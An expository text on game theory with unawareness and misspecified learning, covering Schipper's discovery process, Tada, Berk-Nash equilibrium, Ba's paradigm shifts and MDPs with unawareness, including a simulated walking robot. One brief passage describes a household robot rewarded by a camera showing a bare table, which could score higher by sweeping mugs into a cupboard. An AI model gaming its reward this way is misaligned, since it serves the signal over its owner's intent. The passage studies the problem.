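The proof starts with a process that gives every rationalizable strategy positive probability in every game. By Proposition 3, this process ends at some game Γ*. Players might use any combination of rationalizable strategies in Γ*, and no combination moves the process to another game, so none reveals anything new to any player. Each player therefore keeps the same tree in mind throughout, and the payoffs she would calculate in it for these combinations are the ones she would actually get.

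If the players may choose only among their rationalizable strategies, and may randomize, the restricted game is finite and so has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. No player could do better with a strategy outside the restricted set, because any best response to rationalizable play is itself rationalizable, so this remains an equilibrium when we lift the restriction. The equilibrium also satisfies Schipper's requirement of constant awareness, because nobody discovers anything in Γ*, and his conditions on rationality and beliefs, which hold in any Nash equilibrium.

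The extended delegation game shows that the players need not agree about the game they are in. They also need not agree that discovery is over. Schipper constructs a game with a single equilibrium path, along which both players' awareness stays constant, but one player believes that the other discovers something during play. He suggests that a stricter definition could rule this out, though an equilibrium would then exist only in a narrower class of games.

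### Revealing an option on purpose

The principal could not show the agent her hidden action because he had to move first. A player whose hidden option comes at the start can show it by using it. Schipper's example is based on the battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to do the same thing but disagree about what it should be. Suppose the first player prefers a Bach concert and the second prefers Stravinsky, and each has to choose without knowing the other's choice. If both choose Bach, they get 3 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 1 and 3. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Before any of this, the first player can decide to stay out, which gives him 2 and her nothing. (The payoffs for staying out are Schipper's; the others are illustrative.)

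If the second player knows about this option, she can infer his plan when he comes in. He has given up a certain 2, and only Bach could give him more, so he must be planning to choose Bach, and she chooses Bach too. Game theorists call this forward induction. But if she has never thought of the option, she learns nothing about his plans from his coming in.

Now suppose that they play twice and he can plan for both rounds. In the first round he stays out and gets 2, and she discovers the option. In the second he comes in, she infers that he will choose Bach, and he gets 3, for a total of 5. If he had come in during the first round and she was equally likely to choose either concert, choosing Bach would have earned him only 1.5 on average in that round. Showing her the option is then better in both rounds. But a player who was almost certain that she would choose Bach anyway would do better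 to come in at once and hope for a total of 6. Schipper claims that staying out first is a rationalizable plan, but it isn't the only reasonable one for every belief.

When the same pair repeats the whole two-round game, the second player knows about the option from the start. The first player comes in both times, the two players choose Bach, and neither discovers anything more. According to Schipper, this is the only self-confirming equilibrium in rationalizable strategies.

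The first player's plan depends on treating the two rounds as one game, because Schipper's players do not plan from one game to the next. If each concert were a separate game, he might still stay out because a payoff of 2 looked better than what he expected from the concert, but he could not do it to influence what she would do next time.

### Whether behaviour settles too

Theorem 1 shows that a steady state exists after discovery ends, but not that the players will reach it. Schipper deliberately leaves out the learning this would require. *Unawareness of Actions and Myopic Discovery Process in Simultaneous-Move Games with Unawareness* (Tada, 2022) addresses this problem for games in which everyone moves at once. Tada's players each choose what would have been best against the others' previous moves, without reasoning about each other's rationality. Tada argues that this is more realistic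 because most people are not rational and do not believe in each other's rationality.

Tada proves that the players' views eventually stop changing and that they end up choosing from a set of actions "closed under rational behaviour", or CURB set. If all the players expect the others to choose from such a set, none of them has a best response outside it. He considers only the actions that players are aware of having themselves.

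One of his examples has two players, Colin and David. Colin's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | David plays d1 | David plays d2 | David plays d3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Colin plays c1** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, −1 |
| **Colin plays c2** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Colin plays c3** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 2 |

Colin has not thought of his own c2 or of David's d1. David has not thought of his own d2 or of Colin's c3. Suppose they begin with c1 and d1. Colin discovers d1, and David sees nothing new. Against d1, Colin would get 3 from c1 and −1 from c3, so he stays with c1. David faces the same payoffs and stays with d1, so each keeps getting 3. If they begin with c3 and d3 instead, David discovers c3 and they settle at 2 each.

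Playing c1 and d1 is not an equilibrium of the full game, because either player could get 5 by changing his action. The four cells for c1, c2, d1 and d2 form a prisoner's dilemma, and the players cooperate only because neither has thought of his own way to defect. Each does know how the other could defect, so David looks irrational to Colin, since he seems to turn down 5 and take 3 in every round. Colin puzzles David for the same reason. Watching each other play won't help them discover their missing actions, because each would have to see himself use the action he hasn't thought of.

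Kobayashi and Sasaki (2024), in *Rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium in static games with unawareness*, study steady states in this type of game. Tada describes a series of increasingly strict equilibrium conditions from their work. At level 0, the players do the best they can and are right about what the others do. At level 1, each can also explain the others' behaviour as rational, given what he thinks they are aware of. Higher levels extend this to beliefs about beliefs. Colin and David's play of c1 and d1 meets the condition at level 0 but not at level 1, while c3 and d3 meet it at every level. An equilibrium that meets every level's condition is also "cognitively stable". Sasaki proposed this property in 2017, and it requires each player's actual behaviour to match what the others expect of him, what they think he expects them to expect, and so on.

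Tada also proves that when players know all of their own actions, though not necessarily all of each other's, his process leads to a game in which any cognitively stable equilibrium gives rise to a Nash equilibrium of the full game. The result doesn't guarantee that a cognitively stable equilibrium exists or that the players will find it.

The main convergence result can also be very weak, depending on the size of the CURB set. In matching pennies, the only such set includes every action. Two players who responded to each other's previous moves would cycle repeatedly through all four combinations of heads and tails, even after their views had settled. Tada acknowledges that play may keep alternating within the set.

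Tada also argues that Schipper's existence result may fail in his framework. His counterexample is a version of matching pennies in which Filip has not thought of one of Elena's two actions. In Tada's account, Elena never uses that action, so Filip never discovers it, and she keeps predicting his move wrongly. But the printed example requires an imagined version of Elena to use an action missing from her own view, which Tada's definitions rule out. If we correct this, the real Elena uses the action Filip hadn't thought of in the first round, and he discovers it. The example therefore doesn't establish whether Schipper's result can fail in Tada's framework, and Tada leaves open the question of when it holds.

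The earlier *Awareness as an Equilibrium Notion* (Čopič and Galeotti, 2006) treats what players are aware of as part of the equilibrium, rather than following how awareness grows. Players must all be aware of the actions they use and believe that the others are aware of them too. Their behaviour must also make sense at every level of what they believe about each other.

In one of their examples, two players each have a first and a second action. They get 6 and 4 if both use the first, and 10 each if both use the second. If only the first player uses the second action, they get 5 and 9, and if only the second player does, they get 8 and 7. Suppose each is unaware of the *other's* second action. The second player will use his second action, because 7 is better than 4. The first player did not know that action existed, so there is no equilibrium. But if each is unaware of his *own* second action,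 and thinks that the other is unaware of both second actions, they can stay at 6 and 4 forever. As in Tada's example, players can learn through play what others can do but may never discover their own missing actions.

Čopič and Galeotti also study players who can keep only a limited number of actions in mind. Outcomes that are not Nash equilibria generally occur only when this limit is fairly low, and they disappear as it rises.

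### Conditions on the result

Schipper's construction requires an analyst who knows the full tree. Only someone with that knowledge can tell that nothing more will be discovered. From the second round of the extended delegation game onward, the agent sees exactly what he would see if he already knew everything. A designer who lacks an action can't use the limit on the number of discoveries either, because that limit depends on how many actions are missing. The tree must also be finite, which excludes infinitely repeated games. The models take the players' initial views as given, and Tada notes that neither his work nor earlier work explains how players came to be convinced of them.

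The assumption that players do not look beyond the current game matters less than one might expect in the extended delegation game. A patient principal might be willing to lose 1 by delegating again if this would show the agent what she could do. But the agent would play middle again and discover nothing, so she has no way to show him. Schipper also keeps the same players together. If players met new partners each time, they would have to keep track of how many people in the population knew about each action.

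Forgetting would be a more serious problem, because the proof of Proposition 2 requires that awareness never shrink. Suppose the principal forgot about middle each time she had done the work herself for nine rounds. She would then delegate in every tenth round, get 0 and rediscover middle, so her average payoff would be 0.9 and play would never reach a steady state. This could happen in a firm that replaced its managers without keeping records. Schipper contrasts his approach with the "inductive game theory" of Kaneko and Kline, in which players sometimes experiment and can forget features of the game that seldom appear.

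Players must also recognize a new action when they see it. Tada thinks this assumption may be too strict, giving the example of young children who hear adults talking but can't follow the conversation. In Schipper's model, players even understand at once what a newly discovered outcome is worth to them. Schipper himself raises the objection that Röntgen did not immediately realize X-rays were harmful when he discovered them, but replies that a game which ended before players knew their own payoffs would leave out part of the situation. An analyst could meet this requirement by ending the game later, but a single round of Röntgen's game would then have lasted years.

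## A principal who sees results but not actions

The principal in Schipper's delegation game discovered the middle action because it left her with 0, a payoff that appeared nowhere in her tree. Suppose we change that 0 to 5, which is also what she gets when the agent plays right. She still delegates, and he still plays middle because it gives him 10. She expected 5 and receives 5, so if her payoff is all she sees, she concludes that he played right. He can then play middle in every round without her discovering that the action exists.

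Schipper's framework allows this. A player can't confuse endings that pay her different amounts, because she could use the payoff to tell them apart. But she may confuse endings that pay her the same, and she may not see what the other players received. This rule sets only a minimum on what she notices. A principal who watched the agent at work would discover middle even if it paid her 5. So would a principal who saw the agent's payoff, since her tree has no ending in which he gets 10. Schipper suggests that experimenters may want to assume that players see everyone's payoffs, or even the exact ending.

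In the extended delegation game, the principal's extra action stayed hidden because she never had a chance to use it. Here the agent uses his extra action in every round, but it stays hidden from the principal because she sees results and not actions.

### An action that looks like a mixture of known ones

Luck makes unlisted actions harder to notice. As an illustration, suppose the principal earns 10 if a delegated job succeeds, nothing if it fails, and 1.5 for certain if she does the job herself. She thinks the agent can either work, which succeeds with probability 0.8, or shirk, which succeeds with probability 0.2. She sees whether each job succeeds but not what he did. If he works a share w of the time, she expects a success rate of 0.2 + 0.6w, which lies between 0.2 and 0.8. She therefore expects to earn between 2 and 8 per job by delegating, so she always delegates.

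If the agent also has an unlisted action, a shortcut that succeeds half the time and takes so little effort that he always uses it, the principal will see about as many successes as failures and conclude that he works half the time. More data will not correct her, because an agent who tossed a coin before each job to decide whether to work would also succeed with probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5 every time. Every sequence of results is therefore exactly as likely under her explanation as under the true one.

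Her forecasts are right, but her explanation may mislead her when she tries to change his behavior. If she offers a bonus for success, she expects him to work more often, which could raise the success rate to as much as 0.8. If he still prefers the shortcut, he will keep taking it, and she will conclude that he still works half the time.

### The belief that fits best

If the shortcut succeeds only one time in ten, no mixture of working and shirking can produce the same success rate. But the principal always thought any single job might fail, so no ending is new to her. In Schipper's model, awareness depends on which endings a player reaches, so a surprising number of failures would not by itself add an action to the principal's tree.

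Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study what such a player ends up believing. They distinguish the true game from each player's subjective model, which is a set of probability distributions over what might happen to her after each of her own actions. The model is misspecified if this set leaves out the true distribution. A player doesn't need any idea of what the other players can do, so we can apply the framework to a principal who has never thought of the shortcut.

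Let σ(x) be the probability that a player chooses action x, Q(y|x) the true probability of consequence y after x, and Q_θ(y|x) the probability she would assign to it if she held belief θ. Leaving out any private information she has before acting, Esponda and Pouzo measure how badly θ fits by

K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) Σᵧ Q(y|x) ln[Q(y|x) / Q_θ(y|x)].

This is a weighted version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if θ predicts the right probabilities after every action she uses, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the principal, who always delegates, a true success rate q and a believed rate r give

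K = q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − r)].

| Principal's belief | Believed success rate | Misfit if the true rate is 0.5 | Misfit if the true rate is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He always works | 0.8 | 0.223 | 1.146 |
| He works half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.368 |
| He always shirks | 0.2 | 0.223 | 0.037 |

A set of strategies is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if every player has a belief that meets two conditions:

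- Her strategy is the best available to her given that belief.
- The belief gives positive probability only to values of θ that make K(σ, θ) as small as her model allows.

Nash equilibrium has the same condition on strategies but requires correct beliefs. When the shortcut succeeds one time in ten, the principal's best-fitting belief is that the agent always shirks. She values delegating at 2, so she continues to delegate. She actually gets 1 on average and would do better to take the 1.5. This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium but not a self-confirming one, because her beliefs are wrong about results she sees in every round.

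The measure comes from Bayes' rule, which we can use to compare the best-fitting rate of 0.2 with the true rate of 0.1. Each success halves the odds in favour of 0.1, and each failure multiplies them by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Ten rounds with one success multiply the odds by 0.5 × 1.125⁹, or about 1.44. On average, the logarithm of the odds rises by 0.0367 per round, which is the misfit in the table. Starting from even odds, it takes about ln 20 / 0.0367 ≈ 82 rounds to reach 20 to 1 against her model. But the principal gave a rate of 0.1 no probability at the start, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so it can only move her towards the best-fitting of the rates she considered.

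Better feedback can expose even the shortcut that succeeds half the time. Suppose the principal can check whether the agent used any materials. Working always uses some, while shirking and the shortcut never do. She sees that he never uses any, so under her model he always shirks and only one job in five should succeed, but half of them do. Although the agent behaves as before, the misfit rises from zero to 0.223 nats a round, and she needs only about 13 rounds to accumulate evidence of 20 to 1 against her model.

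Abundant feedback doesn't always help, because a player's own behaviour affects the data she learns from. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, an instructor praises or criticizes a student's performance and then sees the student perform again. The two performances are independent, so her comments have no effect. But by chance, a poor performance tends to be followed by a better one, and a good performance by a worse one. An instructor who overlooks this concludes that criticism helps and praise harms. In equilibrium she criticizes even some above-average performances, and the less she minds giving dishonest comments, the more she criticizes.

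### When beliefs settle

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game in their framework has a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also show that if players learn by Bayes' rule, consider only the current round and eventually settle down, they must settle on such an equilibrium. For technical reasons, they add small random changes to payoffs in this second result. If a player's model includes the truth, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. She may still be wrong about actions she doesn't use, as the Fed was about low inflation, because K gives those actions no weight.

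Players need not settle on one action, however. In another of their examples, a monopolist can sell 34 units at a price of 2 or 2 units at a price of 10, for revenues of 68 and 20. The monopolist's model of demand excludes the true demand curve. Whichever price it always charges, the best-fitting belief makes the other look better. In the only equilibrium, it charges 10 with probability 1/36 and believes that both prices bring in about 67.

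*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) finds a similar division among learners that, like many practical algorithms, draw one model at random from their current beliefs each period and act as if it were true. If the best action under each model produces results that support that model, the learner eventually settles on one model, possibly the wrong one. If the results undermine whichever model the learner is using, its beliefs never converge.

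Esponda and Pouzo's results also require that every possible observation has positive probability under at least one belief the player considers. This excludes the original delegation game, where the principal receives a payoff of 0 that she had not thought possible. Schipper's model covers that case, in which a single round is enough for a discovery, while Berk-Nash equilibrium covers results that the principal's model allows but that occur more or less often than it predicts. Esponda and Pouzo leave for future work sequential games in which players may not know which strategies are available to them, and Schipper notes that unawareness plays no explicit role in their approach. The poor fit of the principal's model is a sign that it is wrong, but doesn't reveal that a shortcut exists.

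### Learners who question their models

The principal would probably reconsider her model eventually, but a Berk-Nash learner never does. After 1,000 rounds with a success rate of 0.1, the odds against her best-fitting belief would be nearly 10¹⁶ to 1, and she would still keep her model. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, objects that people do change models, as economists did when they replaced the Phillips curve with the natural rate hypothesis.

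One remedy is to test the model directly against the data, as the learner in Ba, Cho and Kasa (2015) does. Under her model, the principal expects an average of at least 20 successes in 100 jobs. Even if the agent always shirked, she would see ten or fewer only about six times in a thousand, so that result would let her reject the model without having a replacement.

Ba's own learner compares her current model with a rival. For each model, she calculates the probability of all the results so far, averaged over her initial beliefs under that model. She switches when the probability under the rival, divided by the probability under her current model, exceeds a threshold α > 1. She can switch back by the same rule. A high threshold represents stubbornness or the difficulty of changing how one thinks.

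With a threshold of 20, a principal whose rival model sets the success rate at exactly 0.1 would switch after about 82 rounds. But someone who has never thought of the shortcut has no reason to pick that number. Suppose her rival model instead spreads its initial weight evenly over nine rates, from 0.1 to 0.9. Only a ninth of the weight is on 0.1, so that rate has to fit the results about 180 times as well as 0.2 before she switches. This takes about 141 rounds, even if her current model was certain from the start that the agent always shirks.

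Some wrong models can survive any such comparison. Ba proves that a model can persist against every possible rival if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that a learner using only that model has a positive chance of settling into permanently. The principal's model has one when the shortcut succeeds half the time, because the belief that the agent works half the time predicts the results perfectly. It has none when the shortcut succeeds one time in ten, and a principal who compared her model with the correct one would then be certain to abandon it.

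Whether her wrong model survives also depends on how firmly she believed the right part of it at the start. Suppose she initially gave probability p to the agent working exactly half the time, and the rival model sets the success rate at 0.5. The odds against her model then cannot exceed 1/p. With a switching threshold of 20, she will never switch if p is 5% or more. If p is 2%, the odds approach 50 to 1 as she rules out other mixtures, and she will switch. Ba proves more generally that if initial beliefs are too spread out, some rival is certain to displace the model. In a later version of the paper, *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba adds that a simple wrong model with firmly held beliefs can be more robust than a complex correct one.

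Considering more rivals is only a partial solution. With no limit on their number, some will fit past results well by chance, and a learner may abandon even the true model. Ba shows that the earlier results still hold if the number of rivals is limited and the threshold is high enough for that number. Ba's learner also never experiments to find out which model is better. This helps extreme pessimism about the stock market survive, because pessimists stay out and see nothing to contradict them, while extreme optimists trade and learn from the results. Similarly, a principal who thought delegating was worth less than 1.5 would do every job herself and learn nothing about the agent.

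*Unintended Consequences* (2026) considers an agent who may abandon her initial beliefs about the effects of her actions when she can't explain the evidence. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) instead judges wrong models by the payoffs that people who use them earn. By that standard, a principal who always delegates to an agent with a success rate of 0.1 earns 1 and would lose out to one who does the work herself and earns 1.5. But if the shortcut succeeds half the time, a principal who knows about it and one who doesn't both delegate and earn 5, so competition would not favour the one with the correct model.

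None of these remedies necessarily reveals the missing action. A principal who adopts a success rate of 0.1 has a better forecast and a reason to suspect that her list is incomplete, but she still doesn't know what the agent is doing. She might find out by checking his materials. But Ba describes work by Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2020) on people who pay attention only to data that their current model makes relevant. When the shortcut succeeds half the time, the principal's model predicts the results correctly, so she has no reason to check.

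## A learner that can search for actions it does not yet know

A principal whose forecasts keep failing may suspect that her list of actions is incomplete, but none of the models so far lets her search for the missing ones. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) gives a single decision maker a way to search. The learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process but knows only some of its actions. In every state it has an extra action, called explore, which may reveal an action it does not yet know.

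This learner is aware that there may be actions she does not know about (awareness of unawareness). Halpern and colleagues exclude the learner who lacks this awareness, since she would ignore the actions she had never thought of.

An MDP with unawareness, or MDPU, adds three things to the true MDP: the actions the learner knows at the start, the explore action, and a discovery probability D(j, t). D(j, t) is the chance that the t-th exploration in a state reveals a new action, given that j actions remain hidden there and the first t − 1 explorations revealed nothing. Exploring leaves the state unchanged but may carry a penalty. In chess, for example, exploring means thinking, which uses clock time.

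Halpern and colleagues assume that D never falls as j rises, so more hidden actions never make a discovery less likely. How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone rules out part of the surface with every attempt, so her chance of success rises. If she tests possibilities at random from a fixed set, her chance stays the same. Halpern and colleagues expect the chance to fall for someone looking for a mathematical proof.

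### A search that may never succeed

Suppose only one action is hidden and D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The first exploration succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9 and the third with probability 1/16. In Halpern and colleagues' example, there is one state, the known action gives reward r₁, and the hidden action gives a higher reward r₂. The learner knows all of this, including the value of r₂, but has not found the hidden action. She is like someone who knows how valuable it would be to prove a famous conjecture but has no proof.

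The chance that exploration t fails is

1 − 1/(t + 1)² = [t/(t + 1)] × [(t + 2)/(t + 1)].

The chance that the first T explorations all fail is therefore

(1/2 × 3/2) × (2/3 × 4/3) × (3/4 × 5/4) × … × (T/(T + 1) × (T + 2)/(T + 1)).

Here 3/2 cancels 2/3, 4/3 cancels 3/4, and so on. Only the first and last factors remain, which gives

(T + 2) / (2(T + 1)) = 1/2 + 1/(2(T + 1)).

This is above 50% for every T. It is 54.5% after ten explorations and just above 50% after a million. The learner can find the action only by exploring, so no algorithm's expected average reward can exceed (r₁ + r₂)/2.

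The household robot earned an average reward of 7.7 by carrying mugs slowly, and could have earned 10 by sweeping them into a cupboard. If sweeping is the hidden action and D is as above, the robot can expect an average reward of at most 8.85. "Optimal" in these results means optimal by the reward the learner receives, and the robot is rewarded whenever its camera shows a bare table, however the table was cleared. Its owner would therefore prefer that it fall short of the optimum.

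### What decides whether search works

The outcome depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … For any x between 0 and 1, 1 − x is at most e⁻ˣ, so the chance that T explorations all miss a hidden action is at most

exp(−[D(1, 1) + … + D(1, T)]).

If the sum of the discovery probabilities grows without limit, the chance of a miss falls to zero. If the sum is a finite S and no single exploration is certain to succeed, the chance of a miss never falls below (1 − c)^(S/c), where c is the largest discovery probability. In the example, c is 1/4 and S is about 0.645, so this bound is about 48%, close to the true limit of 50%.

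Halpern and colleagues prove that a learner can come to play near-optimally whenever the sum diverges. This means that for any shortfall ε and any risk δ, however small, she can get within ε of the best achievable average reward with probability at least 1 − δ. When the sum converges, no algorithm can promise this for every MDP that fits what the learner knows, as long as some hidden action could beat the known ones. She may still do well in a particular MDP, for instance if the hidden actions are all worthless. Telling her the number of states, the number of actions and the highest reward does not remove the obstacle. (If there is only one state, the condition for failure uses D(j, t) instead, where j is the number of actions she lacks.)

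When the sum diverges, how fast it grows determines how long the search takes. The table shows how many explorations it takes to reduce the chance of missing a single hidden action to a given level. In the third row, D falls at a rate that makes the chance of a miss after T explorations 1/(1 + ln(T + 1)).

| Discovery probability D(1, t) | Miss of 1 in 100 | Miss of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 every time | 459 | 917 |
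| 1/(t + 1) | 99 | 9,999 |
| Falls more slowly to a miss, as described above | about 10⁴³ | about 10⁴³⁴² |
| 1/(t + 1)² | never | never |

The search with D = 1/(t + 1) has an even chance of success on the first attempt, but it later falls behind the steady search because each further reduction in risk takes longer. After T explorations the chance of a miss is 1/(T + 1), so cutting the risk a hundredfold takes about a hundred times as many explorations. With a steady 1% chance, it takes only about 458 more. The third search would eventually succeed, but it would take too long to be practical. Halpern and colleagues prove that the learning time is polynomial in the relevant quantities, including 1/δ, if the sum grows at least as fast as a multiple of ln T. If the sum grows only like ln(ln T), the time is exponential. In that case, they advise a robot's designer to have engineers write the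 actions by hand.

All of this assumes that D does not fall as j rises. Halpern and colleagues give an example that violates this assumption, D(j, t) = 1/(t + j). The chance that T explorations all miss is then j/(T + j). A learner who knows that at most ten actions are hidden can reduce this chance to at most 1% with 990 explorations. But if she has no upper limit on j, there could still be 8,910 hidden actions after 990 failures, in which case she had a 90% chance of finding nothing. The sum of D(1, t) diverges in this example, so the usual test would wrongly predict success.

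### Deciding when to stop

Halpern and colleagues' algorithm, URMAX, extends RMAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz designed for learners that know all their actions. RMAX starts by assuming that every action in every state earns the highest possible reward, and plays the policy that would be best if this were true. Once the learner has tried an action K₁ times in a state, RMAX replaces that assumption with the observed results for that action and state, and computes a new policy. Until then, the action looks attractive, so in each round the learner either earns close to the best possible reward or is likely to learn something about an unfamiliar action.

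URMAX treats exploring in much the same way but gives it a separate limit, K₀. After K₀ explorations in a state, it sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so the learner stops. K₀ is the smallest number M for which

D(1, 1) + … + D(1, M) ≥ ln(4N/δ),

where N is an upper limit on the number of states. By the exponential bound above, K₀ explorations will all miss a hidden action with probability at most δ/(4N). One such search in each of the N states carries a total risk of at most δ/4. The formula uses D(1, t) even though several actions may be hidden, which is safe because extra hidden actions cannot lower the chance of a discovery.

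With three states and a risk δ of 5%, the sum has to reach ln 240, or about 5.48. This takes 549 explorations per state if D is always 0.01, and 365 if D is 1/(t + 1). If D is 1/(t + 1)², the sum never passes 0.645, so K₀ does not exist.

Learning what the known actions do may take far longer than finding new ones. K₁, the number of times the agent must try each action in each state, is at least (4NTR/ε)³, where N is the number of states and R is the highest reward. T is the mixing time, the number of steps a policy needs before its average reward comes within ε of its long-run value. With three states, a highest reward of 10, a mixing time of one step and an ε of 1, the formula requires 1,728,001 trials of each action in each state. This is a worst-case figure chosen to make the proof work, and would be a poor guide to how long a real robot needs.

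The learner may not know N, R, T or the number of actions. A later version of *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) therefore has URMAX start with low guesses. It abandons a run if it finds more states, more actions or a higher reward than it had guessed. Otherwise it plays the policy it has found for long enough that poor rewards during the next search will barely affect the average. Then it raises every guess by one and starts again. The guesses eventually become large enough, but the algorithm cannot detect when they have, so it runs forever, unlike Schipper's discovery process.

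### A robot that learned to walk

Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, tried the method on a simulated DARwIn-OP, a commercial humanoid robot that is 45 centimetres tall and has 20 joint motors. The robot started at the centre of an arena with a 5-metre radius and earned a reward equal to the distance it gained from the centre. Each action was a sequence of four sets of target positions for the joints and lasted about half a second. An action counted as useful if it moved the robot without making it fall.

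The robot was "unaware" of actions only in a weak sense, because the program could generate every sequence of joint positions. Rong and colleagues count the robot as aware of an action only if a programmer had supplied it or the robot had simulated it and found it useful. The search therefore turned primitive actions, a list of motor commands, into described actions, a repertoire of steps.

Each of the three trials lasted 24 hours. In the first two, the robot tested random sequences of joint positions. Each of six leg and ankle joints could take two positions in one trial and three in the other. In the third trial, a human expert gave the robot hints: a series of joint movements that resembled walking, a ready-made action for standing up, and the advice that the mirror image of a useful action was probably useful too. The ankles could also take ten positions in this trial, because small differences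 there determine whether the robot falls.

| | Coarse, random search | Finer, random search | With an expert's hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | 16.8 million | 282 billion | 6.6 trillion |
| Useful actions found | 131 | 89 | 180 |
| Best average reward (metres per action) | 0.043 | 0.068 | 0.084 |

The robot found more than 15 ways of reaching the edge of the arena without falling, the best of which was walking backward. Rong and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. Random sequences of actions moved the robot at most 0.342 metres before it fell. Searching for useful actions and repeating each one produced only one stable gait, which moved the robot at 0.0058 metres per second.

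The best URMAX gait was clearly faster, but its speed is uncertain. Rong and colleagues report 0.084 metres per second in the text, but their table gives 0.084 metres per action, which would be about 0.17 metres per second. The best known walking speed for this robot is 0.341 metres per second. Rong and colleagues also say the finer version found more useful actions, although their count fell from 131 to 89. Each setting had one trial, so the differences could be due to chance, and the third trial changed the ankle positions as well as adding hints. Rong and colleagues report that bad hints made the robot do worse than random search.

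The theory guarantees little within 24 hours. In the coarse version, each random test has a constant 1 in 16.8 million chance of finding a particular sequence, so the sum of these probabilities diverges and the robot can learn to play near-optimally. But reducing the chance of missing that sequence to 1 in 10,000 would take about 155 million tests, or more than two years at half a second each. The finer version would take about 41,000 years. The robot still learned to walk because many different sequences would work. Because it was simulated, it could also fall any number of times.

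Suppose a good teacher gives the learner at least a fixed chance β of finding a hidden action on its next attempt, however many attempts have failed. Rong and colleagues prove that the learning time then depends on the number of useful actions instead of the number of possible ones. If β is 0.01, the number of tests falls from 155 million to 917.

### Where the discovery probability comes from

These results take D as given. A designer can calculate D if the search tests a fixed set of possibilities at random, and a teacher's record may justify a lower bound on it. In both cases, somebody can already describe a space that contains the missing action. It is harder to see how to obtain D if the learner has no such description. Halpern and colleagues mention a first-time video game player who thinks that only the arrow keys matter, when the game also responds to eye movements. They also point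 out that every proof is in principle an English text, but a mathematician looking for a proof does not think of herself as searching through texts.

In this model, D is the learner's own subjective probability. This makes the model usable but weakens the guarantee, which holds only if D is accurate. Suppose a learner with three states and a δ of 5% believes that D is always 0.01, when it is really 1/(t + 1)². She stops after 549 explorations and thinks her chance of having missed a hidden action is 0.4%, when it is actually 50.1%. She can't detect the error from her results, because she would also have seen 549 failures if there had been nothing to find.

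D also determines what a learner should conclude from failure. If she starts out thinking one hidden action is as likely as none, 549 failures at D = 0.01 reduce the probability of a hidden action to 0.4%. At D = 1/(t + 1)², the probability never falls below a third, however long she searches.

Halpern and colleagues explain a falling D by saying that someone who fails to find a proof will come to believe that none exists. But D(j, t) already assumes that j actions remain to be found, so doubts about whether there are any should not affect it. A better reason for D to fall is that people usually try their most promising ideas first, so a proof they haven't found after trying those is probably hard to find.

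A designer cannot tell from past searches whether the sum of D diverges, because that depends on how D behaves arbitrarily far into the future. For example, D could stay at 0.01 for 10,000 explorations and then fall like 1/t², so that the sum converges. This matters less if she has a deadline, because she then needs only a reliable lower limit on D up to that deadline. She can use it in the exponential bound to get an upper limit on the chance of a miss.

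### Placeholders for unknown moves

Schipper outlines another way to model suspicion, which Halpern and Rêgo had used earlier. The player's game tree includes imaginary moves, with labels like "something" or "another thing", that stand for actions she can't describe. Each move has a payoff because she has to value it somehow.

His example is a game between two players, whom we can call Ann and Ben, who always receive the same payoff. Ben first decides whether to stay out, which gives each of them 4, or come in. If he comes in, Ann chooses top or bottom while Ben chooses left, centre or right. With left or centre he risks getting 0 for the chance of 5. As far as he knows, right always gives 3. But if Ann has chosen bottom and Ben right, Ann moves once more and has two options. One gives the 3 that Ben expects. He has never thought of the other, which we can suppose gives 8. (The 8 and the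 placeholder payoffs below are illustrative.)

An unsuspecting Ben will never come in and choose right, because 3 is less than the 4 he gets by staying out. So he never discovers Ann's other option. Ann knows about it, but she can't use it unless he comes in.

Now suppose Ben suspects that Ann could do "something" after bottom and right, and values it at 6. If he thinks that with probability q she will choose bottom and then take this unknown move, coming in and choosing right is worth 3(1 − q) + 6q to him. This is more than 4 if q is above one third. In Schipper's version, coming in and choosing right becomes Ben's only rationalizable plan because he expects Ann to take the unknown move. She does, he discovers what it is, and they play the same way from then on.

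If Ben valued the placeholder at 4 or less, he would stay out and continue to suspect that there is an action he doesn't know. Schipper observes that a player's awareness of unawareness can survive in a steady state only if she decides not to investigate it further. But Schipper offers no theory of how players value placeholders. The value Ben assigns determines whether he ever finds the payoff of 8, and it need not be related to that payoff.

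Schipper also remarks that experimenting is more attractive if the game will be repeated, although his players consider only the current game. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 10% chance that Ann has an extra move worth 8 to him and would use it. Choosing right once has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5, which is 0.5 less than staying out. In each later round he gains 4 over staying out if the move exists, or 0.4 on average, so the experiment is worthwhile if at least two more rounds follow. A learner in an MDPU has even more reason to explore, because Halpern and colleagues judge her by her long-run average reward, which no finite number of explorations can reduce.

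### Valuing what one cannot foresee

*Unintended Consequences* concerns agents who may be wrong about what causes what, including how other people will respond. In one example, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects people to hunt snakes, which would give him a payoff of −1, compared with −2 if he does nothing. But people also breed snakes to collect the bounty, some of the snakes escape, and his payoff is −5. Like the principal in the delegation game, he learns from an unexpected payoff that the other side has an extra action. He then changes his beliefs and withdraws the bounty.

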